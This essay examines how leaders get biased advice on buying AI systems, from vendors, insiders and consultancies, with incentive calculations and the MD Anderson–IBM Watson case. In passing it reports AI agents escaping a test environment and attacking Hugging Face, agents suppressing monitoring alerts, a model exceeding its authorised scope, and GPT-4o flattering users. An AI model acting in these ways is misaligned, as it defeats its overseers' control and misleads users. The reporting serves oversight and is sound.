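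Recent guidance on AI puts more weight on checking what vendors claim. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's memorandum for boards, warns that American regulators do not let companies rely on a vendor's statements without independent validation. It cites the Federal Trade Commission's action alleging that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid inadequately tested and monitored an AI system from an outside supplier. Shareholders could also sue directors for failing to oversee AI risks. Law firms earn money from such warnings, but the Rite Aid case at least shows that a buyer can't pass its responsibility to the supplier.

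The memorandum recommends that boards ask whether a task needs AI, set their risk tolerance and approval thresholds, and pay for periodic reviews by independent auditors. It adds that one review at purchase is not enough, because vendors change their models afterwards. The network operator's vendor must therefore announce any model change, and the system must go back to drafting plans offline until it passes the same tests again.

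## Advice from inside the organisation

The technology chief at the hypothetical network operator knows the AI system better than anyone else the chief executive can ask, and will earn a bonus if the company installs it. Employees who give advice are often in this position. They see the test results first and know which tests were rushed, but their pay and careers depend on the organisation they advise.

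### What employees gain or lose

Frontier developers pay many of their employees partly in shares. A successful launch makes those shares more valuable, including the ones held by the people who test the model for dangers. Asking ten employees instead of one therefore does little to reduce the bias. Developers also pay launch bonuses when a system goes live, but a rare failure may come years later, after the employees who earned the bonuses have left.

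Shares can also discourage criticism from people who have left. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, from its standard exit agreements, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). A spokesperson said the company had never taken back shares employees had already earned, even from people who refused to sign, and never would. But someone whose savings are mostly in company shares may keep quiet because they are unsure whether they could lose them.

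Saying no can also damage a career. Suppose an engineer at the network operator suspects a fault in the AI system. If the fault is real, the system will fail and cost the company 200 million dollars. A delay to look for the fault would cost 2 million. The company should therefore want to hear any suspicion that is more than 1% likely to be right.

The engineer would personally lose 100,000 dollars from a failure, through lower bonuses and a damaged reputation. Objecting costs her about 5,000 dollars in reduced chances of promotion, and has a one in four chance of changing the decision. If q is the probability that the fault is real, she gains by objecting only when

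q × 1/4 × 100,000 > 5,000, so q > 20%.

If the engineer follows her own interests, the company never hears about suspicions between 1% and 20%. Cutting the cost of objecting would help, but it would have to fall from 5,000 dollars to 250 before she reported everything the company wants to know. If her objection were certain to change the decision, she would speak up once her suspicion reached 5%. Many engineers would speak up at much lower levels of suspicion because they care about the people a failure would hurt.

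Loyalty to a system can also bias an adviser in its favour without any calculation. Someone who has spent two years building a system has already explained away many small problems with it, much as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' account did with their clients' books. A leader cannot fix this by paying the builder differently.

Insiders at the same company can also disagree about how much priority safety gets. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future powerful models, wrote in 2024 that safety culture and processes had taken second place to "shiny products". John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that summer, said that a lack of support for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, was not his reason for leaving. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports both statements. Each man saw only part of the company, and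 Schulman had reason to stay on good terms with former colleagues.

### How summaries lose doubt

Suppose another engineer at the network operator tests the AI system on 100 switching plans and finds no dangerous ones. She writes, "No dangerous plans in 100 tests, none of them in storm conditions." Her manager shortens this to "No dangerous plans in testing." The technology chief tells the chief executive that the system passed its safety tests, and the board hears that it is safe, although nobody has lied.

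The missing number matters. If 3% of the system's plans were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent tests would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%, which could mean almost 120 dangerous plans a year if the system makes 4,000, and storms might produce more.

Managers also leave out whole objections. Suppose that half of all projects raise a serious reservation among the people doing the work, and that each of four managers in the chain passes it on with a probability of 70%. A reservation then reaches the chief executive only 24% of the time. If the chief executive hears nothing, the probability that there was a reservation falls only from 50% to 43%, so the silence offers little reassurance. With one manager instead of four, the probability would fall to 23%.

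Decision-makers can also hear a doubt and set it aside because other evidence looks better. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead with the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later and said that releasing it had been the wrong call.

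People often enjoy flattery, so the fault the testers had sensed may have improved the results of the user trial. OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This account comes from OpenAI, however, which would find it easier to admit a misjudgement than commercial pressure.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a formal route for internal advice on dangerous models. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or their designee makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

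OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. This document draws on the advisory group's recommendations and must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. This is a good rule because it makes someone write down conditions like the storm that the network operator's managers left out. But the group only advises, and a written justification for going ahead need not record who argued against it.

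The framework mainly covers OpenAI's released models and applies to internal use only in some cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. A committee that mostly judges releases may hear little about the experiments that precede them.

Management can also reorganise the teams that advise it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Members of a dissolved team may continue its work elsewhere in the company, but safety staff would be right to notice that their team exists only as long as management wants it.

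Anthropic has given one internal adviser more formal power. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The officer, however, was a co-founder with a large stake.

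Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports and published safety plans. It also dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company can now consider its competitive position before deciding whether to pause. This makes internal advice more important, because a warning no longer automatically leads to a pause.

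### What OpenAI's board heard in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives an example in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one.

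The board's case against Altman also relied on second-hand information. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, wrote a memo of about 50 pages for the independent directors. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the removal, as 24tv.ua reports.

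OpenAI disputes that safety was the reason for Altman's removal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the company's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review attributed the removal to a loss of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't settle what Altman told the directors about the approvals, since inaccurate reports about safety could themselves destroy trust. Most of the directors who commissioned the review had joined after Altman's return, and they had an interest in ending the dispute.

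Toner's request for documents is the easiest part of this story for other leaders to copy, because a director can check whether an approval exists without understanding the model.

### A warning that prevailed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the same reason. An agent stays within scope when it does only what its task permits, such as reading a file without changing it.

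Internal advice can therefore stop a launch at a company with a strong financial interest in going ahead. But by September the Hugging Face attack had made such behaviour an urgent public matter, and another incident would have been very expensive for OpenAI. In the engineer example, an objection would be more likely to succeed under these conditions, and the engineer would risk less by making it. The same test results might have met more resistance in June.

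It is also hard to know how often executives act on internal warnings. When they do, the public usually sees a delay and may never learn the reason. Ignored warnings come to light mainly when something goes wrong. Judging a company by its known cases therefore overlooks many of its good decisions, as well as the bad ones that happened to do no harm.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company told CNBC (2026) that they had violated its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

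Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him orally, without details, why it was firing him, and that talking to METR had been his job. He had also warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said the company had implied he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers said in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

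Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

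OpenAI's research leaders also said that they found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their full statement.

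Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information, and managers can be quicker to enforce it against someone who has annoyed them. Testing this would require knowing whether OpenAI treated less critical employees the same way after similar violations. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not publishing that information, but without it outsiders have little basis for a firm opinion.

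Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but ITPro reports that in November the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. OpenAI had also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Signing the agreements is better evidence of its sincerity, but doesn't explain the dismissals.

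The dismissals may discourage colleagues from speaking up, whoever is right about them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true, objecting has become riskier, and some doubts that would have reached OpenAI's leaders last summer may no longer reach them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to thezvi. A clear rule would help even if every dismissal was justified, because careful people who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might be forbidden.

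OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board.

### What a speaking-up policy protects

OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is more detailed than its competitors' rules for employees who raise concerns. The policy is dated 12 January and was in force when the company dismissed the three researchers. How much it protects employees depends on whom they tell.

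| Who hears the concern | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
| A manager, or colleagues at work | No retaliation for a concern in good faith |
| The Compliance team, openly or through an anonymous line | The same, and a review |
| A regulator, the police or a legislator | The same, with no duty to tell OpenAI first |
| An outside evaluator or a journalist | No general protection; unauthorised disclosure counts as misconduct |

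Good faith here means a reasonable belief that someone may have committed misconduct or that a safety concern needs more attention, so an employee can be wrong and still be protected. European Union law also protects some public disclosures, for example when an employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

METR is not a regulator, so an employee who shares information with it relies on the company's permission. Korbak had that permission as part of his job, but he says he lost the job because of his communication with METR. OpenAI's policy doesn't settle which side was right, but it leaves people who work with evaluators in a weaker position than people who call the California Attorney General.

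OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30, but it sets no such deadlines for a safety concern. When reviewing a safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information. They may escalate the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. They may also conclude that the decision already had "appropriate stakeholder involvement", although a bad decision can meet that standard too.

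In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, compares the policy with the previous version. It found that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no way for an employee to go directly to the board's committee, and no clear sign that the promise against retaliation is legally binding beyond what the law already requires. The policy also lacks a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, which AIWI says California's law on frontier AI requires. OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

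AIWI also cites research in which employees who had reported internally made up over 90% of retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier. The figure alone is therefore not a reason to avoid internal channels, but AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is still sensible.

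Other developers have published less. Anthropic has a policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none when AIWI wrote in January 2026. Their employees may have good protection, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check.

### Two boards and a lawsuit

The board is supposed to notice when internal advice fails. OpenAI has two boards, one for a non-profit foundation and one for the company it controls, which has investors and hopes to sell shares to the public. The foundation's directors must put its mission first, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board.

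Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The foundation had agreed with California's Attorney General to add a second director from outside the company's board within a year. *OpenAI Report Card* considers this arrangement inadequate because a director who has just helped the company pursue a higher valuation must then judge, for the foundation, whether the company is moving too fast.

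The website also lists directors' interests in OpenAI's business partners. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, another partner. These are conflicts of interest, but the shareholdings alone can't support the website's stronger claim of a pattern of self-dealing.

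The overlap has a benefit, because a foundation director who also sits on the company's board hears about problems first-hand, while a wholly separate board would depend on what managers chose to tell it. Adding more directors who see everything the company's board sees but owe the company no duty would help most, since two out of 11 can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the rest.

On 16 November 2026, California sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety, that the company broke its own internal policies, and that it "ignored or missed signs" of agents escaping the test environment in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, the company admitted that it had lost control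 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

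Leaders need to know whether people ignored the warning signs or missed them. If managers ignored signs that employees saw, the company should examine its incentives and how it handles objections. Protecting employees who speak up would not have helped if nobody saw the signs. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. AP reports that in October the company also found that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts. When an agent suppresses an alert, employees don't see the warning and so can't pass it on.

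### Signs of filtered advice

A leader cannot see doubts that others have removed from the advice, but a series of decision files without dissent can be a sign that this has happened. Suppose five people review each critical system, and each has a 20% chance of finding something to object to. If they judge independently, about a third of the files will contain no objections, so one such file is weak evidence that doubts were removed. The chance of six in a row is about 1 in 800. Real reviewers share information and opinions, which makes such a run more likely, but a leader who has never seen a written objection should still ask why.

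Asking everyone to record an objection doesn't solve this, because people will write harmless ones. It is better to ask each reviewer what result would have made them say no, and whether anyone looked for it. Some objectors also have conflicts of interest. The officer who would be blamed for an accident may object to everything, which makes their objections about as uninformative as the project head's approval.

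Another sign is that the safety lead can reach the leader only through the head of the project. The leader should meet the safety lead alone and regularly, including when nothing is wrong, so that a meeting doesn't look like an accusation. The board should have the same access, since a chief executive can also filter advice. If the safety lead's pay or next job depends on the head of the project, they may hold back criticism even in private.

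Confidence that grows with each summary is the easiest sign of distorted advice to check. The network operator's chief executive can compare the engineer's original sentence with the one that reached the board. The engineer wrote that the system had been tested 100 times, but never in a storm. The board read that the system was safe, although nobody had run another test in between. The chief executive can then phone the engineer and ask how she expects the system to behave in a storm.

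## Advice from consultants who also sell AI systems

Unlike employees, outside consultants do not depend on the network operator's technology chief for promotion. They have also seen how other companies handled similar decisions. But the consultancy in the example hopes to install the system it is assessing, and many of the best-known consultancies now have agreements with the companies that make AI systems.

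### What clients pay for

In a November 2026 essay, Moshtagi, a former PwC consultant, and Kapoor, a computer scientist, describe four services that clients want from consultants besides analysis. Consultants judge what to study and what the evidence means. They coordinate managers with competing interests. Their reputation makes a recommendation more credible to people such as the board. They also offer accountability, because they could lose the client, and perhaps their fee, after a failure.

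The essay argues that these services will keep consultants in business even as AI takes over much of the analysis. That may well be true, but some of the services are hard to reconcile with honest advice.

Judgement depends on experience. Moshtagi and Kapoor point out that McKinsey advised on nearly 2,500 mergers and acquisitions between 2013 and 2017, while a client might make only a few. They also concede that consultants struggle to judge the quality of their own strategic advice, because results take years and depend on many other factors. A consultancy is unlikely to have seen more than a handful of AI agents that plan switching on electricity networks, so it has less experience to draw on when advising about them.

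Executives who seek credibility from an adviser may favour one who agrees with them. If the operator's technology chief has already settled on the system and needs the board's consent, a famous firm's endorsement would help a great deal, but its objection would leave the chief worse off than having no report. The chief will therefore look for a consultancy that is likely to endorse the system, and consultancies that want the work have a reason to be agreeable.

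The board sees the consultancy's name but not how readily it endorses unsound systems. Suppose half of all critical AI systems are sound, and a strict consultancy endorses every sound system and 20% of the unsound ones. Its endorsement raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to 83%. An agreeable consultancy that endorses every sound system and 80% of the unsound ones raises it only to 56%. If the two firms are equally famous, the board will probably give the agreeable one's endorsement far more weight than it deserves. The directors should at least ask who chose the consultancy and which other firms were considered.

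Coordination has a similar drawback. The head of the field crews may resist the system because of a real danger, but a consultant whose job is to win the crews' cooperation will tend to see the resistance as the problem.

The investor Mo Koyfman said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that companies "want a throat to choke", meaning someone to hold accountable. But the amount a consultancy can lose is limited. In the earlier example of the engineer, a failure would cost the operator 200 million dollars, and the consultancy would cover less than 5% of that even if it returned all 9.4 million dollars of its revenue from the project. Having someone to blame may be worth more to the chief executive personally than to the company.

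### The partnerships of 2026

AI companies need consultancies because many businesses have been slow to buy. In a McKinsey survey reported by Mint, about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 employees said their organisations had not begun to scale AI across the business. More than half of nearly 4,500 chief executives told PwC they had seen no significant financial benefit from it. These results could mean that companies need more help or that AI was not worth much to some of them, and a consultancy earns more if its clients believe they need help.

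In February 2026, OpenAI announced "Frontier Alliances" with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents inside companies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), the partnerships last several years, and each firm invests in a dedicated practice group and OpenAI-certified teams. OpenAI gives them technical resources, early insight into its product plans and access to its researchers.

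McKinsey and BCG mainly advise leaders on where to start and how to reorganise, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect OpenAI's Frontier platform to clients' data and software. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, describes all four as "helping sell and implement" Frontier. OpenAI announced no payment terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a consultancy earns anything extra when its client chooses Frontier.

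In April, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for its 120,000 partners, which include consultancies, software companies and resellers. The fund supports training, prototypes, assessments of how much a client could gain from AI, and "usage incentives" for partners and their customers. Google also places its own engineers alongside those of firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, and gives some firms, including McKinsey and BCG, early access to its models.

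Consulting Magazine (2026) reports that Google plans to spend the money within 12 months, partly on co-funding projects and "pre-sale activities". Pre-sale work happens before the client agrees to buy, so Google may be helping to pay for the study a client uses to decide whether it needs Google's product. The head of Google's partner programme called the partners "important channels for distributing AI technologies". That describes a sales force, which should worry a client who wants independent advice.

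Spread evenly, the fund would come to 6,250 dollars per partner. The large consultancies will surely get much more, but their own spending may influence them more than Google's. According to The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026), PwC has committed 400 million dollars and KPMG 100 million. Both will want to earn that money back. The article also says that partners earn up to 7.05 dollars for every dollar customers spend on Google Cloud. The invented consultancy earns far less, 25 cents per dollar, from 9 million dollars of installation work on a 36-million-dollar contract.

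Anthropic made an agreement with Deloitte in 2025 to develop products for particular industries, and it also works with other consultancies, according to Mint. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has commercial ties to three competing developers, including Anthropic.

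### When the AI company is the consultant

AI companies have also begun to do consulting work themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with $4 billion of investment and kept majority control, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Anthropic has a comparable venture and, according to Ward-Brennan's *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* (2026), also plans an AI consultancy in Europe with the private equity firm Hg.

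TechInformed notes that OpenAI's new company diagnoses what a client needs and then builds the working system. Like a car mechanic, it sells the remedy for the problem it finds. But clients at least know that a company with OpenAI's name will recommend OpenAI's systems. They may be less careful with a consultancy that has a similar interest but calls itself independent.

OpenAI says that McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini are among the investors in the deployment company. Axios offers a generous explanation, that the firms will learn more about OpenAI's plans and pass this on to clients, and a cynical one, that OpenAI has persuaded them to pay for their own replacement. Both could be true, and either way the three firms now have a direct financial interest in OpenAI's sales.

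That interest may be weaker than it looks. Axios reports that investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. If these terms also apply to the consultancies, one more client for OpenAI will often not change what they receive, so they have less reason to steer clients towards OpenAI than they would if they held ordinary shares. Their income from installing OpenAI's products probably matters more than their investment.

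### How each form of pay pushes the advice

At a profit margin of 20%, the network operator's consultancy earns 80,000 dollars on its 400,000-dollar advice and would earn 1.8 million on the 9-million-dollar installation. If its recommendation raises the chance that the operator buys from 40% to 80%, the consultancy gains an expected

(0.80 − 0.40) × 1,800,000 = 720,000 dollars.

The recommendation is worth nine times the consultancy's profit on the advice. Even a report that raised the chance of purchase by five percentage points would be worth 90,000 dollars, more than that profit. The consultancy could give the advice away, because the 320,000 dollars it costs to produce is less than half of what the recommendation is worth to it.

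Consultants can also earn from a sale in other ways, which do not all distort advice in the same direction. Like the rest of the example, the rates below are invented, because the partnerships' public announcements do not include such figures.

| Form of pay | Terms | Profit if the operator buys | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral fee | 3% of the first year's price | 0.36 million | One vendor and a quick signature |
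| Resale margin | 10% of the three-year price | 3.6 million | One vendor, more licences and a long contract |
| Training subsidy | Lifts the installation margin from 20% to 25% | 0.45 million extra | The product that staff already know |
| Implementation work | 9 million at a 20% margin | 1.8 million | Any system that takes a lot of work to install |
| Outcome-based pay | 6 million, plus 6 million if repairs become 10% faster within a year | A loss of 1.2 million or a gain of 4.8 million | A system that reaches the target |

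A referral fee is money a vendor pays an adviser for bringing in a customer. The adviser receives it when the customer signs and has no further stake in whether the system works. Vendors can also refer customers to advisers. Google Cloud offers some smaller partners "referral opportunities" without explaining what they are. If Google sends these firms clients, they have a reason not to annoy Google even when no fee is involved.

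A reseller keeps a share of the price, so it earns more from every extra licence and every extra year of the contract. The chief executive wants the right to leave the contract after the first year. A consultancy with the resale margin in the table would lose 2.4 million dollars if the operator used that right, so it might well call the exit clause an expensive distraction.

Training subsidies from a vendor can bias a consultancy's advice, even though the consultancy receives them whatever any particular client decides. Staff who already know the vendor's product can install it faster, which lowers the consultancy's costs and makes that product more profitable than a rival's. The consultants may also sincerely think it is the better product because it is the one they understand.

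A consultancy that also installs systems has a financial reason to recommend complicated ones over simple ones. If the operator bought an ordinary scheduling program that cost 1 million dollars to install, the consultancy would earn 200,000 dollars instead of 1.8 million. If the program would have worked just as well, the bigger installation is overtreatment.

Outcome-based pay seems the fairest, and Mint reports that it is becoming more common. In the table, the work costs the consultancy 7.2 million dollars. Write q for the probability that repairs become 10% faster. The consultancy expects to profit from the installation only if

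6 + 6q > 7.2, so q > 20%.

A consultancy on these terms does not want to install a system it expects to fail, which is an improvement. But the target covers only speed, so the consultancy has a reason to argue against the operator's rule that a person must confirm a line is dead before work starts, because that check slows repairs. If an accident happened in the third year, the consultancy would already have its bonus. A leader who pays for results should therefore write limits on harm into the same contract and have someone other than the consultancy measure the results.

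All these payments except the training subsidy depend on the client buying something, and none rewards a consultancy for advising the client to leave things as they are.

### The consultancies' defence

Consultancies reply that they work with several rival AI companies. McKinsey describes its alliance with OpenAI as part of an "open ecosystem" of technology providers. Accenture has partnerships with OpenAI and Google and an agreement with the French developer Mistral. Moshtagi and Kapoor advise consultancies to stay neutral between model makers if they want to survive.

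A consultancy with ties to several vendors has little reason to push one vendor's product if those ties are about equally profitable, but they may not be. Deloitte is buying 100,000 licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise and setting up a business group around it, according to Futurum's *Google's $750M Partner Bet Resets the Agentic Channel Playbook*. A large customer can complain to Google and knows the product from daily use, but its consultants might find it awkward to tell a client that the product is poor.

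Older partnerships sometimes reduce a consultancy's incentive to favour a new partner. Kahn notes that the four firms in OpenAI's alliance also work closely with established software companies, such as Salesforce and Microsoft, whose products Frontier could replace. This probably makes the firms less eager to favour OpenAI. But even if a consultancy has ties to every vendor, none of them pays it when a client hires more planners instead of buying a system, so rival partnerships reduce bias about which system to buy but do very little to reduce bias about whether to buy one.

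Fast Company Middle East's *How Google's partnership with consultants could derail enterprise AI adoption* argues that the partnerships tie consultancies' profits to how much AI they can sell. Its author, himself a consultant, expects their advice to put speed ahead of security and compliance, and says an objective consultant would help clients stay free to change models. He discloses that his own firm may sell Xerox products to its other clients, and he presumably gains when clients distrust the large firms. His advice on flexibility is still sensible, because the best model changes so often.

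Consultancies also say that they depend on repeat business, so bad advice would cost them more than it earned. Whether this is true depends on how often clients find out. Write V for the profit that the consultancy expects from the network operator in later years, and d for the probability that the operator, having bought on bad advice, discovers this and never hires the firm again. If the system is unsound and the consultancy honestly advises against it, there is still a 40% chance that the operator buys it and pays for the installation. If the consultancy recommends the system, the chance rises to 80%, but V is at risk. In millions of dollars, the dishonest answer pays better whenever

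0.8 × (1.8 − d·V) > 0.4 × 1.8, so d·V < 0.9.

If the later work is worth 6 million dollars in profit, honesty is more profitable only if the operator has more than a 15% chance of discovering dishonest advice. That chance might be realistic for a car repair, but it is less likely for a critical AI system, whose failures are rare and have many possible causes. If the chance is 5%, the later work has to be worth 18 million dollars, ten times the profit on the installation. The consultancy could also lose other clients if a failure became widely known, but companies seldom want to publicize their expensive mistakes.

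The prospect of repeat business can make the bias worse. The technology chief decides whether to rehire the consultancy and has a bonus that depends on the rollout, so a consultancy that advised against the system would displease the person it relies on for future work. If the company buys agents, it will also need updates and further installations, which the consultancy can sell.

A consultancy also has more to lose by telling a client that it doesn't need AI when the consultancy's other business is shrinking. In Britain, general consulting and advisory revenue at the four largest accounting firms fell in the last financial year, while AI and technology work and mandatory regulatory work grew, according to Ward-Brennan. BCG calls AI a "significant and fast-growing share of our work".

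Concern for its reputation also deters a consultancy only from bias it notices. A partner who sincerely thinks the system is sound, like the auditors who believed their own advice, never weighs the risk of being caught giving a biased opinion.

The consultancies' best argument is that they know the products because they install them. An installer has seen which connections break and how a client's staff use the system, while a consultant who has never installed one may know only the marketing material. Some of this knowledge is recent, though. Semafor's *OpenAI deepens consulting ties* (2026) reports that clients found many consultants lacked AI expertise, and several firms now require it for some new hires. Accenture began a large OpenAI certification programme in December 2025, according to TechInformed. Such a certificate presumably shows that someone can work with OpenAI's products, but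 not that they can tell when a client should avoid them.

A consultancy that sells AI systems can still offer useful knowledge from its installations if the client asks for details that others can check. The network operator could ask for a list of every similar system the consultancy has installed, with the names of people to phone, and ask how many of those systems clients later switched off. It could also ask when the firm last advised a client against buying an AI system. Client confidentiality may limit the answers, but if the firm cannot describe even one such case anonymously, the chief executive has some evidence that it rarely gives that advice.

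The operator could go further and bar the adviser from doing the installation. That would remove the consultancy's expected gain of 720,000 dollars, but the firm might lose interest in the job or charge much more for the advice.

### MD Anderson and IBM Watson

A project can become expensive when outside firms profit from its continuation and the usual approvals do not apply, as happened at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In October 2013, the hospital and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, software meant to help doctors choose treatments. It relied on Watson, an IBM system much older and more limited than today's AI models.

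The University of Texas System later reviewed how the hospital had bought the system and put the total cost at more than 62.1 million dollars, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. IBM received 39.2 million dollars and PwC 21.2 million, according to a Forbes article quoted by Best Practice AI. About a third of the money therefore went to PwC, which the hospital had hired to create a business plan around a product that no hospital was yet using to treat patients. PwC may have done more than write the plan, because the total also covered project management and development by outside firms.

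According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, IBM's first contract with MD Anderson was for only 2.4 million dollars, and renewals brought its total to about 39 million. The trade magazine CIO reports that almost all of the money for IBM and PwC was spent without board approval. The healthcare site DOTmed adds that the fees were consistently just below the threshold for board approval, and that the hospital spent 11.59 million dollars of donations it had not yet received.

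Other checks failed too. The hospital signed most of the agreements without competitive bidding, according to a press article on MacSurfer. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, who was married to the hospital's president, reportedly did not get approval from the IT department (Engadget, 2017). The people best placed to question whether the system would work with the hospital's other software therefore had little say in buying it.

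The project's focus moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to the Forbes account on Best Practice AI. By the end of 2016, MD Anderson had put the project on hold. The hospital had meanwhile installed a new medical records system, which the software would have needed to work with. IBM told Forbes that the project was a success and that the hospital could probably have used the product if it had chosen to continue the project.

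The published findings show that IBM and PwC together earned about 60 million dollars from a product that never reached routine use. Neither firm's income seems to have depended on whether it did, and the hospital, which had paid for everything itself, bore the loss. The findings do not show that PwC gave biased advice. The university's review covered the purchasing, so it cannot settle whether IBM was right about the software.

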